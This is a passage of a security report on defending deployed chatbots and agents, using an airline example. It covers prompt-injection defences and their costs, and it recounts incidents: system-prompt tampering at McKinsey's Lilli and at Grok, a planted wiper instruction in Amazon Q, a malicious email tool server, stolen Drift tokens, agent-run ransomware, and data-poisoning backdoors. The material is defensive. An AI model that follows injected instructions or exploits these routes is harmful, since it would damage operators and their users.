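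The policy would also have blocked an honest email containing the customer's own account number, because that number would carry the same label as the attacker's. The airline can have the bot ask her to type the number into the chat, which takes her a few seconds. The amount is harder to handle because it has to come from the receipt. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample payment policy that rejects an untrusted amount as well as an untrusted recipient. Under that policy, the airline's bot could never pay a hotel claim without a person involved. The version above accepts the amount and relies on the $200 limit, so an attacker could still raise a $140 claim to $200.

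Before a tool sends information out, the policy checks that the recipient is permitted to read it. If a plan combines two records, only people who may read both may read the result. Airline staff could therefore read a summary of two passengers' bookings, but neither passenger could, and the policy would block an attempt to email it to one of them.

### What the protection costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks on and off. They also tested their own agent, Randori, whose checks are always on. The task figures come from runs without attacks.

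| System | Model | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 in 240 runs |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 in 231 runs |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 in 382 runs |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 in 357 runs |
| Randori, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 in 432 runs |
| Randori, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 in 432 runs |

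These completion rates come from only 16 tasks, so their margins of error are large, from about 19 to 27 percentage points. The table leaves out the CaMeL attack runs that didn't finish. Still, the checks greatly reduced CaMeL's completion rate on both models.

The policy checks stopped few extra attacks on AgentDojo, because separating the two models had already stopped almost all of them. About two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack needed a tool call that would never appear in the plan. But AgentDojo's attacks are older than CaMeL, so none were written to get round it, and fixed attacks made several weaker defences look good too. The separation broke down in one case where the planning model was told to read a file and follow its instructions. The model wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any tool, so only the policy checks could stop someone who controlled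 the file from controlling the tools.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, describes its drawbacks as comparatively modest and says they should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Garby and colleagues' results suggest that better models will solve only part of the problem, because even a more capable planner can't complete a task that the policy forbids. The two models both scored 37.5% with checks on, which Garby and colleagues attribute to rules so strict that many tasks become impossible.

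Limiting the agent's tools should be easier for the airline than for a general assistant, because the airline's refunds follow the same few steps each time and it can write its policies around them. An agent that a bank customer asks to pay whatever bill is in a file is much harder to secure.

### FIDES and its successors

Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, uses similar labels but lets the agent plan as it goes. It hides untrusted results in variables. The agent may read a variable if it can't continue otherwise, but from then on FIDES treats the agent's whole context as untrusted and blocks consequential actions that require a trusted context.

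FIDES also lets an agent get limited information from a text without reading it. The agent can send a second model a question that has a restricted set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can turn a "no" into a "yes", but a yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction. An operator may decide to trust such an answer enough to let the agent continue. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because few of the tasks needed it.

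The tests used GPT-4o. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the last gives the number of successful injections across all four settings.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
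| FIDES, without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

Hiding untrusted text lets the agent complete many more tasks under the policy checks, except in travel, where many tools were safe to use even in an untrusted context. But the protected agent still completes far fewer tasks than an unprotected one. The gap is widest in banking and Slack, where over 40% of the tasks are data-dependent. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

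The zeros leave out three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successful with the checks on. Costa and colleagues inspected these by hand and excluded them, along with similar cases for the other agents. Some of these cases were calls that the policy had blocked. Others were actions that the policy allowed, or attacks that altered text without changing what the agent did.

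Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, think such comparisons are unfair to protected agents. In real use, an unprotected agent would ask a person to approve its risky actions, so it is scored as if it had unlimited approvals, while the protected agent is scored as if it had none. They propose counting the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. At *k* = 0 the agent has to comply with every policy by itself, and as *k* grows, people can approve more of the calls that the policy would block.

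Prudentia, an agent that builds on FIDES, tells its planner about the policies so that it can avoid actions that would need approval. On AgentDojo, it completed without approvals up to 9% more tasks than FIDES did, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action. If an email contains ten errands, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten.

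With fewer requests, people might read each one more carefully, which would address the fatigue problem. But one careless approval now covers everything in the email, including any hidden line. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals and assumed that people would give them correctly, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

Randori goes further and lets the planning model decide, before it reads any untrusted data, which values the program may treat as trusted. This is largely how Randori completes tasks that CaMeL's policies forbid. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability, task completion fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

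CaMeLoT adds a check before the plan starts. CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so it may block the last step of a job after the program has carried out the others. CaMeLoT checks every path the program could take and rejects the plan if any path might break a rule. If the airline required an employee's approval before any hotel refund, CaMeLoT would reject a plan with a path that skipped the approval. It would then describe that path to the planning model, which would write another plan. CaMeLoT treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

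### What the guarantee leaves out

These systems control which actions untrusted text can cause, but they don't ensure that the text is true. The reading model can still return a false amount or an empty summary, and the bot can still pass a false telephone number to a customer. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only alter text as real injections, so a bot with a score of zero can still mislead its users.

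Labels also record a value's source, and a trusted source can be wrong. If the airline marks its help library as trusted, a false article by an employee passes every check. Output from a trusted tool that an attacker has altered also passes.

Users sometimes tell an agent to follow the instructions in a document. Both successful attacks on Randori came from a task in which the user asked the agent to read a file and pay as instructed. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, so the agent followed the attacker's instructions by doing what the user asked. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers encountered the same problem and excluded it from the attacks they aimed to stop. Blocking it with labels would require forbidding all payments based on files.

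CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's message as trusted. This suits an office assistant working for one employee, but anyone can use the airline's chat box. If a customer lies about a cancelled flight to get a refund, CaMeL treats her request as legitimate, and only the refund tool's check against the booking records will stop the payment.

FIDES doesn't prevent every leak either. Someone who can observe which tools the agent calls, or how long it takes, may be able to infer something about the private data behind its choices. Costa and colleagues accepted this risk because blocking it would rule out too many useful actions.

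Finally, the software that tracks the labels can have bugs. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the result counted as trusted. In another case, a program changed a public value only if a bank balance was low. When the balance was high, the value stayed the same and kept its public label, although anyone who read it could tell that the balance was high. They built Randori on an interpreter whose tracking rules they had proved correct in a computer-checked proof. The proof covers only the interpreter, so the operator still has to label its data sources correctly and put a check on every tool that can do harm.

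## Protecting the prompts, code and accounts behind the bot

Anyone who can edit the code for the airline's refund tool can delete its checks. An attacker could also change the system prompt, the list of tools or the setting that selects the model. These changes don't require tricking the model, because its developer trained it to follow the operator's instructions and it can't detect that an attacker wrote them.

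A sentence that an attacker adds to the system prompt affects every customer until someone finds it, while a hostile email affects only the conversations in which the bot reads it.

### Rewriting the standing instructions

Lilli is a chatbot that the consulting firm McKinsey built to help its roughly 40,000 staff search the firm's past research and do client work. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by the security startup CodeWall broke into Lilli's database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the break-in took two hours and $20 of model usage.

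In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, CodeWall describes how it broke into the platform, called Lilli. McKinsey had left the documentation for Lilli's API open to the public. An API is a set of addresses, called endpoints, where other programs can send requests. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, and 22 of them accepted requests without a login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to the database.

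That endpoint had an SQL injection flaw, although McKinsey's programmers had used parameterised queries for the values in each search. The requests arrived as pairs of field names and values, and the code pasted the field names straight into the database command. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that parameterised queries don't protect column names. A programmer has to check those against a fixed list and reject everything else.

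The agent noticed the flaw when the database's error messages repeated its field names word for word. It made 15 more attempts, learning a little about the command from each error, until real data came back. Price said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall also tried a widely used free scanner, which missed the flaw too.

According to CodeWall, the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the firm's research. It also found system prompts and model settings, which CodeWall counts as "95 configs across 12 model types". The prompts were in the same database as the chats, and the flaw allowed writing as well as reading, so an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single request or encrypted them for ransom. CodeWall does not claim that its agent changed any prompts.

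CodeWall's own wording doesn't make clear how many of the 95 items were prompts or whether its agent could have changed all of them, though Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) and a security director quoted by The Stack both describe them as 95 "writable system prompts". The exact number matters little, because a change to one widely used prompt could have affected thousands of consultants.

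McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed a vulnerability and said the firm had fixed it within hours. It said McKinsey's investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement doesn't mention prompts or write access. CodeWall had also listed 728,000 files, but a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that these were stored separately and "never at risk". Both accounts of the files could be true if the agent had only the file names.

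An independent commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), finds the flaw credible but the claimed scale unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or sample requests, and it didn't separate what its agent could reach from what it retrieved. In CodeWall's favour, Price says McKinsey's team read and amended the post before publication. An outsider could probably have changed Lilli's instructions, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

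CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The commentary rightly calls this too absolute, because a database can log every change and who made it. But the operator has to turn on that logging and keep the logs where the attacker can't edit them.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies about unrelated subjects. One user had asked about a picture of a dog. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints the company's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, circumventing xAI's review process. xAI restored the old prompt and promised extra checks on employees' edits, a 24-hour monitoring team, and public copies of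 its prompts.

According to xAI, this was an inside hijack by someone who used their access without permission. xAI didn't name the person or explain how the edit got past review, and no outside investigator has confirmed the account. Grok's replies also blamed a "rogue employee", but a model has no independent source of information about who edited its prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for another prompt change that February that stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk and Donald Trump as sources of misinformation.

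### Changing the software and the tools

In July 2025, an attacker put a destructive instruction into an extension that many programmers use to add Amazon Q, a coding agent, to their code editor. According to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the instruction was to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that the added code ran when the extension started and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line program. The attacker intended the agent to do the deleting with the user's own permissions.

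AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to an access token for GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code. An access token is a kind of key, unrelated to the tokens a model reads. Amazon's automated build system held one with more permissions than it needed. The attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

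The hacker told 404 Media that he had submitted a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) adds that he did so on 13 July and claimed to have then received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". Amazon released the altered version, 1.84.0, on 17 July. The extension had more than 964,000 installations over its lifetime, but that figure covers all versions. The attack failed because the added code contained a syntax error, and AWS says it changed nothing in customers' systems.

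A developer can also make an approved tool malicious through an update. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that a tool server called postmark-mcp, which let AI assistants send email, was copying every message to its developer's server. The first 15 versions had worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field. The package was on npm, a public library of software components, under a name that suggested it came from the email company Postmark. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package.

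Neither the model nor a person approving its actions was likely to notice the extra recipient, which appeared only in the tool's code. The model called the tool to send an email, and the tool sent it and reported success. An approval screen showing the exact tool call would have listed only the recipient the model had specified.

Koi, which sells a defence against such packages, published damage figures that are guesses. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in use, and arrived at 300 organisations sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives about 1,643 downloads in total, which casts doubt on the weekly figure. The theft is better established, because Postmark describes it and so does a public record of malicious software, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). The developer later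 deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept working.

Coding agents can also be attacked through the projects they open. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that a malicious project's configuration files could run commands automatically in Amazon Q's plugins once the user accepted a prompt to trust the project.

### Stealing the bot's keys

Drift, made by Salesloft, is a sales chatbot that companies put on their websites. Customers can connect it to other software, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. An OAuth token lets one program use another on a customer's behalf without a password.

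According to the investigators' findings on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud account and took the OAuth tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported that by September nobody had established how the attacker first got into the GitHub account.

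Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Some of the stolen records were customer support cases, which often contain such secrets because people paste them in when asking for help. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. A week later, Google's investigators found that the theft went beyond Salesforce and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

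The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected. The true total is probably between these two numbers.

This was mainly data theft, since there is no report that anyone changed how the Drift chatbot behaved. But it shows that defences around a model matter little when someone steals its keys, because the attacker never had to send the chatbot a message. Salesloft also took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September to secure it, which left customers without the bot for 11 days.

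### Altering the weights

Changes to model weights are harder to find than changes to a prompt, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have trained the model further or adjusted its outputs. If so, that was the operator's own choice and not a hijack, but an attacker who gained control of the weights could also change a bot's answers without touching its prompt.

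An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger. The largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to steal data.

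An operator that runs its own copy of a model can compute a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one the developer published. This detects a swapped or edited file, but not a backdoor that was already there when the developer published the hash.

The airline rents its model and never has the model file. If the provider offers a fixed version, the airline can select that instead of the newest one and restrict who can edit the setting. It should also run the same test conversations before and after each model change. These tests will catch a general change in behaviour, but probably not a backdoor whose trigger the airline doesn't know.

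### Controlling every change

Wharton recommends treating prompts and retrieved documents as some of an organisation's most valuable assets, with version histories, access controls, records of changes and a way to undo them. The table shows how six controls would have affected the cases above. For Lilli, the scenario is an attacker trying to rewrite the prompts.

| Control | Lilli | Grok | Amazon Q | Drift | postmark-mcp |
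|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store prompts apart from user data | Stopped | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Require a second reviewer | No effect | Stopped, if software enforced it | Probably stopped | No effect | No effect |
| Sign releases | Stopped | Stopped, if the edit skipped the release system | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Pin tool versions | No effect | No effect | Stopped for users who delayed updating | No effect | Stopped for existing users |
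| Compare running files with approved ones | Found sooner | Found sooner | No effect | No effect | Found sooner |
| Use short-lived, narrow keys | No effect | No effect | Stopped | Reduced | No effect |

**Storing prompts apart from user data.** The airline should keep its system prompt with its reviewed code, not in the database that holds customers' chats. The chat software's database account should not have permission to change prompts. An attacker who found a flaw like Lilli's could then still read the chats but couldn't give the bot new instructions. Because the chats would still be exposed, every endpoint should also require a login. The settings that determine which documents the bot retrieves and whose records it may read should be kept separate in the same way, because D'Angelo notes that editing them can change a bot's answers without changing its prompt.

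**Requiring a second reviewer.** When someone in customer support wants to change the refund wording, a second person should compare the old and new versions before the change goes live. Someone bypassed xAI's review process, so the airline's software has to enforce this rule. No employee's account should be able to edit the live prompt, and the release system should reject any change that lacks a second person's approval. In an emergency, one person could restore an earlier approved version but not write a new one.

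The same rule on the Amazon Q repository would probably have blocked the added code, unless the stolen token also had permission to turn the rule off. Automated systems should therefore never have that permission.

**Signing releases.** After approval, the release system computes a hash of the prompt, code and tool descriptions and signs it with a private key. The hosting code checks the signature before it loads anything and refuses files that don't match. Someone who rewrote the prompt in a database would have no valid signature for the new text. Signing doesn't catch malicious changes that get through review. It would not have helped with Amazon Q, because the malicious code was part of Amazon's official release and a signature would only have confirmed that it came from Amazon.

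**Pinning tool versions.** Pinning means installing one exact version of a tool, with its hash, and keeping it until someone approves another. Users who had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp would not have received the malicious version 1.0.16. Pinning would not have protected new users who installed that version first, so the airline should also check who publishes a package. Postmark had not published a tool server on npm.

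Waiting before adopting a new version makes pinning more useful, because other people may find a problem with it first. AWS published its warning six days after it released the altered extension, and OSV listed postmark-mcp nine days after the malicious version came out. A two-week wait would have been long enough in both cases. Waiting also delays fixes for known flaws, so staff should be able to approve an urgent security update early after reading what it changes.

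Pinning can't fully protect the airline from its outside hotel-price service, because the service runs on the supplier's computers. The airline can pin the tool's description and reject any changed version, but the supplier can change the program behind it at any time. So the airline should send the service only the city and dates it needs for a search, never a passenger's name or booking number.

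**Comparing running files with approved ones.** Every few minutes, a separate program should compare the prompt, tool descriptions and code in use with the approved copies, and alert staff to any difference. Some parts of a prompt change by design, such as the date or the customer's name, so the program should compare the template before the hosting code fills them in. With this check, xAI could have learned of the May edit within minutes, rather than after strange replies attracted attention.

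The comparison has to use the prompt the bot is actually running. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly published Grok's full prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. But in July 2025, Willison noticed that a sentence xAI had blamed for antisemitic replies was missing from the entire history of its published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

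**Using short-lived, narrow keys.** A key that expires after an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that works for a year. The airline's hosting code can request a new key for the booking system every hour. The key should also permit only the tasks the bot performs. If the token in Amazon's build system had allowed only reading the repository, the attacker couldn't have used it to add code.

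Short lifetimes alone would not have stopped the Drift thefts, because the attacker also took refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Restricting the internet addresses from which a token works would have helped more. Salesloft says all of Drift's legitimate traffic came from a known set of addresses, while much of the attacker's came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. If Salesforce accounts had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own addresses, the requests sent through Tor would have failed. An attacker with enough control of Drift's cloud account might still have sent requests from inside it.

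Salesloft has since shortened sessions on its internal systems, strengthened logins for privileged users and stopped using personal access tokens (long-lasting keys tied to one employee) for its GitHub repositories. A company that rents a complete chatbot from a vendor like Salesloft can't review the vendor's code or sign its releases, but it can decide what the bot's token may read. For example, if a sales bot only needs to add new contacts, its token shouldn't be able to export every support case.

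## Preparing for a lockout or a ransom demand

An attacker with the airline's keys or an administrator's password may stop the bot instead of changing its answers. In a lockout, an attacker cuts off the operator's or users' access to a bot, with or without demanding money. Whether the attacker has any leverage to demand money depends on how they stopped the bot and what copies the operator has.

### Four ways to disable a bot

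Encryption gives an attacker the most leverage for a ransom demand. The attacker can encrypt the bot's settings, its document index or, if the operator runs its own model, the model's weights. These can't be read without the key, so an operator with no other copy must rebuild them or try to buy the key. Attackers have encrypted configuration records, and at least one has built a program to encrypt model files.

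Seizing the administrator's account is a weaker basis for a ransom, because the company that hosts the account can check who the rightful owner is and reset the password. Attacks on login systems are common. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* gives a figure of 87% for attacks on the systems that control access to a network, based on a 2026 survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by Semperis, a security company. The survey covers whole companies, so it isn't evidence that anyone has held a chatbot's account for ransom.

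An attacker can also use up the bot's budget. Thieves steal language model keys to run their own requests at the owner's expense, which is called LLMjacking. Suppose the airline's bot costs $300 a day and the airline has a monthly limit of $10,000. A thief who spends $1,000 an hour would reach the limit within ten hours, and the provider would then refuse the bot's requests too. A daily limit of $600 would reduce the loss but stop the bot after 36 minutes, so the airline also needs an alert that goes off well before the limit. Using up the budget is a poor way to extort money, because the airline can cancel the stolen key and give the bot a new one with its own budget.

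Finally, an attacker can plant text that makes the bot refuse to answer, like the false copyright claim that Forcepoint found on a web page. The operator can end the refusals by finding and removing the text, so a ransom demand would work only until then.

### Two attacks by JADEPUFFER

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig published two accounts of an attacker it named JADEPUFFER, both by its director of threat research, Michael Clark. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes a break-in through Langflow, a tool for building chatbots and agents. Older versions have a flaw that lets anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. The attacker searched the server for keys to language models, cloud accounts and databases, then attacked a production database on a different server. Sysdig called this the first ransomware operation that an AI agent had run from end to end.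 However, HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* reports that a person chose the victim and that someone had obtained the database login beforehand.

The database server also ran Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software. The attacker added an administrator account, encrypted 1,342 configuration items, and deleted the originals and their history. The attacker left a ransom demand in a new table, with a Bitcoin address and an email contact, and then deleted entire databases. According to a comment in the attack code, a copy of the data already existed on another server, but Clark found no evidence of one.

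Paying the ransom could not have restored the settings, because the attack code generated a random key, displayed it once, and never saved it or sent it anywhere. The money might not have reached the attacker either. The Bitcoin address is a working wallet, but it is also a standard example in developer documentation, and Clark couldn't tell whether it belonged to the attacker or to a stranger. In Scholes's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, compares the attacker to an amateur.

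The code displayed the key, so a recording of the program's output might still contain it. Victims of such an attack should therefore save the logs and an image of each affected machine before wiping anything.

The attacker soon returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built encryption program called ENCFORGE. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that ENCFORGE looks for about 180 types of file, including model weights, training data and the vector indexes that bots use to search documents. It encrypts only parts of each file, which takes much less time than encrypting the whole file and still makes it unusable.

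ENCFORGE encrypts the files with a new key, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only the matching private key can decrypt it, so an attacker who holds the private key can choose to restore the files after a payment. In the ransom note, the attacker threatens to delete the decryption key if the victim doesn't make contact within seven days. ENCFORGE has no code for sending data over a network, and Clark saw no evidence of data theft during the session, so the attacker had no apparent basis for threatening to publish the files.

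### How far to trust these accounts

Sysdig sells products that detect this kind of attack. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* noted that neither the victim, the police nor another security company had confirmed the first case.

The Langflow server was probably a honeypot, a decoy that researchers leave open to attack so they can study what happens. In his first account, Clark mentions a file saved "inside the jail" and text planted for the attacker to read. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), he says Sysdig was able to "seed that system" with hidden instructions. Earlier Sysdig findings about attacks on Langflow also came from honeypots, according to VPNCentral's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours*.

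If the server was a decoy, no business depended on the machine where ENCFORGE ran. Clark also says in the podcast that no models were accessible from it. The Hacker News points out that Sysdig published no count of the encrypted files, so the evidence shows that the attacker tried to encrypt files but not how many ENCFORGE encrypted.

The first attack probably harmed a real organisation, because Clark says the database server belonged to a third party. But Sysdig hasn't named the owner, and it reconstructed the attack from code it captured at the Langflow server. The count of 1,342 also appears in the attacker's ransom note. It isn't clear from either account whether the encrypted settings were related to a chatbot.

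An operator with a backup can restore an encrypted model. Clark claims that encrypted models can't be restored, but in the same article he discusses restoring from backups and recommends offline copies. He estimates that rebuilding a model costs $75,000 to $500,000, and warns that a backup may be weeks or months out of date. An outdated backup is a problem for unfinished training and for data that changes daily. But the weights of a finished model stay the same until someone trains it again, so an operator that copies them at each release can recover the exact version its bot was using. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB and can be copied in about 12 minutes at 200 MB a second.

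### Whether anyone has lost a deployed bot

Drift's customers lost access to their chatbot when Salesloft withdrew it from their websites after the token thefts, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Salesloft (2025) confirmed on 11 September that customers still couldn't reach it. No attacker had locked the chatbot, but customers' own backups would have been little help because Salesloft ran the software.

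Neither the two JADEPUFFER accounts nor the Semperis survey adds a second example. In the survey, 44% of ransomware victims reported that attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems, but that could mean anything from a stolen key to an encrypted model. Ransomware could plausibly take a company's chatbot out of service, given what ENCFORGE was built to do, but the evidence so far is of an attempt against what was probably a decoy.

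### What to copy and where to keep it

Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, recommends in the podcast that organisations list all their AI systems and record where each one is, what it connects to and what data it can reach. The airline already has a table of who can change each part of its bot. For recovery, it also needs to know which copy of each part to restore.

| Part | What the airline keeps | When it makes a new copy |
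|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool descriptions and settings | Approved versions, with their hashes | After every change |
| Hosting code | The code and the exact software libraries it uses | After every release |
| Help library | The original articles and their edit history | Every night |
| Customers' emails and memory | The text, with dates and account numbers | Every hour |
| Document index | The index and the name of the model that built it | Every week |
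| Keys | A list of what each key opens and who can replace it | After every change |
| Rented model | Its name and version, and a tested alternative | After every change |

The list of keys should not contain the keys themselves, because the airline will replace them after an attack anyway. The index needs a note of which model built it, because each model turns text into numbers differently. If the provider has withdrawn that model, the airline can't use the old index for new questions and has to build another.

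Ordinary backups aren't enough, because attackers look for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Exposed Server Reveals Rhysida Affiliate's AI Use in Cyber-Attacks* describes an attacker working with the Rhysida ransomware group who systematically targeted victims' backups before encrypting anything. The magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* reports that the 3AM group's first recorded step in an attack on a group of UK schools was to get the stored login details for their backup system. The attack lasted from 10 to 19 September 2026 and encrypted 37 machines.

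The airline should therefore keep one set of copies offline, on storage that it disconnects from the network after each copy. It can keep the hourly copies in immutable storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. Both kinds of storage need logins separate from the ones administrators use every day. The copies contain customers' emails, so the airline should encrypt them and store the decryption key somewhere other than the servers it may lose.

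The airline should also keep old copies, such as one from each month of the past year, so that it has earlier versions to compare and restore. The attacker in the Drift case had access to Salesloft's code for months before stealing the tokens, so a backup from the previous week could already have contained something the attacker had added.

### Restoring in a safe order

If the airline restores its data before removing the attacker's access, the attacker can encrypt it again. The 3AM group created two administrator accounts by separate routes, so deleting one would have left the other working. JADEPUFFER's attacker set up a task on the Langflow server that contacted the attacker's machine every 30 minutes. Before restoring anything, the airline should remove every administrator account it can't explain, reset the rest, and build new servers instead of cleaning the old ones.

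The new servers must not have the flaw that let the attacker in. Langflow 1.3.0, for example, fixes this flaw, but The Hacker News recommends at least version 1.9.1 because attackers have since exploited others.

The next step is to replace the keys, because fixing the software doesn't cancel a key that someone has already copied. This can take longer than restoring the service. DysruptionHub's *Acquia tells customers to replace security keys after cyberattack* (2026) reports that the cloud company had restored its main tools by 2 December, but its customers still had to replace keys and reconnect the services they use to release software.

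An operator may also have to act before a vendor explains what went wrong. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft urged Drift customers to reconnect the chatbot to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. Salesloft didn't mention in the alert that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). A customer who took the request for routine maintenance might have put off reconnecting.

With new keys in place, the airline can load the approved code and system prompt and check their hashes. Then it restores the help articles, emails and memory, and builds a new index from them. Restoring the old index would be quicker, but an attacker could have altered it without changing the articles.

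The restored bot also needs testing before customers use it. In *Rethinking Ransomware Protection Targets for AI Systems*, Min and Kwak (2026) argue that an AI system can behave wrongly even after all its files are restored. They recommend recording its behaviour before an attack and comparing it with its behaviour after recovery. This is good advice, though the comparison may miss a backdoor. Min and Kwak point out that an attacker who had planted one could demand money to make the model reliable again.

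They go too far, though, in suggesting that a model restored from a backup may make decisions differently. An exact copy of the weights is the same model. If it behaves differently, either the attacker altered the weights before the backup was made, or something else has changed, such as the prompt, the documents or the software.

The airline should reconnect the bot's tools last, starting with the help search and leaving the refund tool off until staff have tried it on test bookings. A bot that can only answer questions is still useful to most customers, and its mistakes do less harm.

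### How long the airline would be without its bot

Suppose the airline has 400 GB of articles, emails, memory and settings to restore. Copying it at 200 MB a second takes 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. The text comes to two million passages, and indexing them at 500 a second takes 4,000 seconds, or 67 minutes. The table adds the other steps, using example times that the airline would need to replace with its own.

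| Step | Assumption | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reset administrators' accounts | Four accounts, 15 minutes each | 60 |
| Build new servers | Automatic, from approved code | 30 |
| Copy the data | 400 GB at 200 MB a second | 33 |
| Build the index | Two million passages at 500 a second | 67 |
| Replace keys | 12 keys, 10 minutes each | 120 |
| Run test conversations | Staff read 60 answers, one minute each | 60 |
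| Reconnect tools and try refunds | On test bookings | 30 |

Doing these steps one at a time takes six hours and 40 minutes. If one engineer first replaces the keys that copying and indexing need, those two jobs can run while the engineer replaces the rest. That could cut the total to about five hours.

If the storage delivers only 20 MB a second, copying takes more than five and a half hours. If the indexing service accepts only 50 passages a second, indexing takes 11 hours. The airline should measure both rates by restoring the whole bot on spare servers at least once a year, which will also show whether anything is missing from the copies.

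The calculation also assumes that staff know how the attacker got in and which copies are clean. Finding that out can take much longer than everything in the table. Salesloft was still working to confirm the root cause almost a week after Drift went offline. The airline should plan to be without its bot for several hours if all goes well, and a couple of weeks if not.

### Serving customers in the meantime

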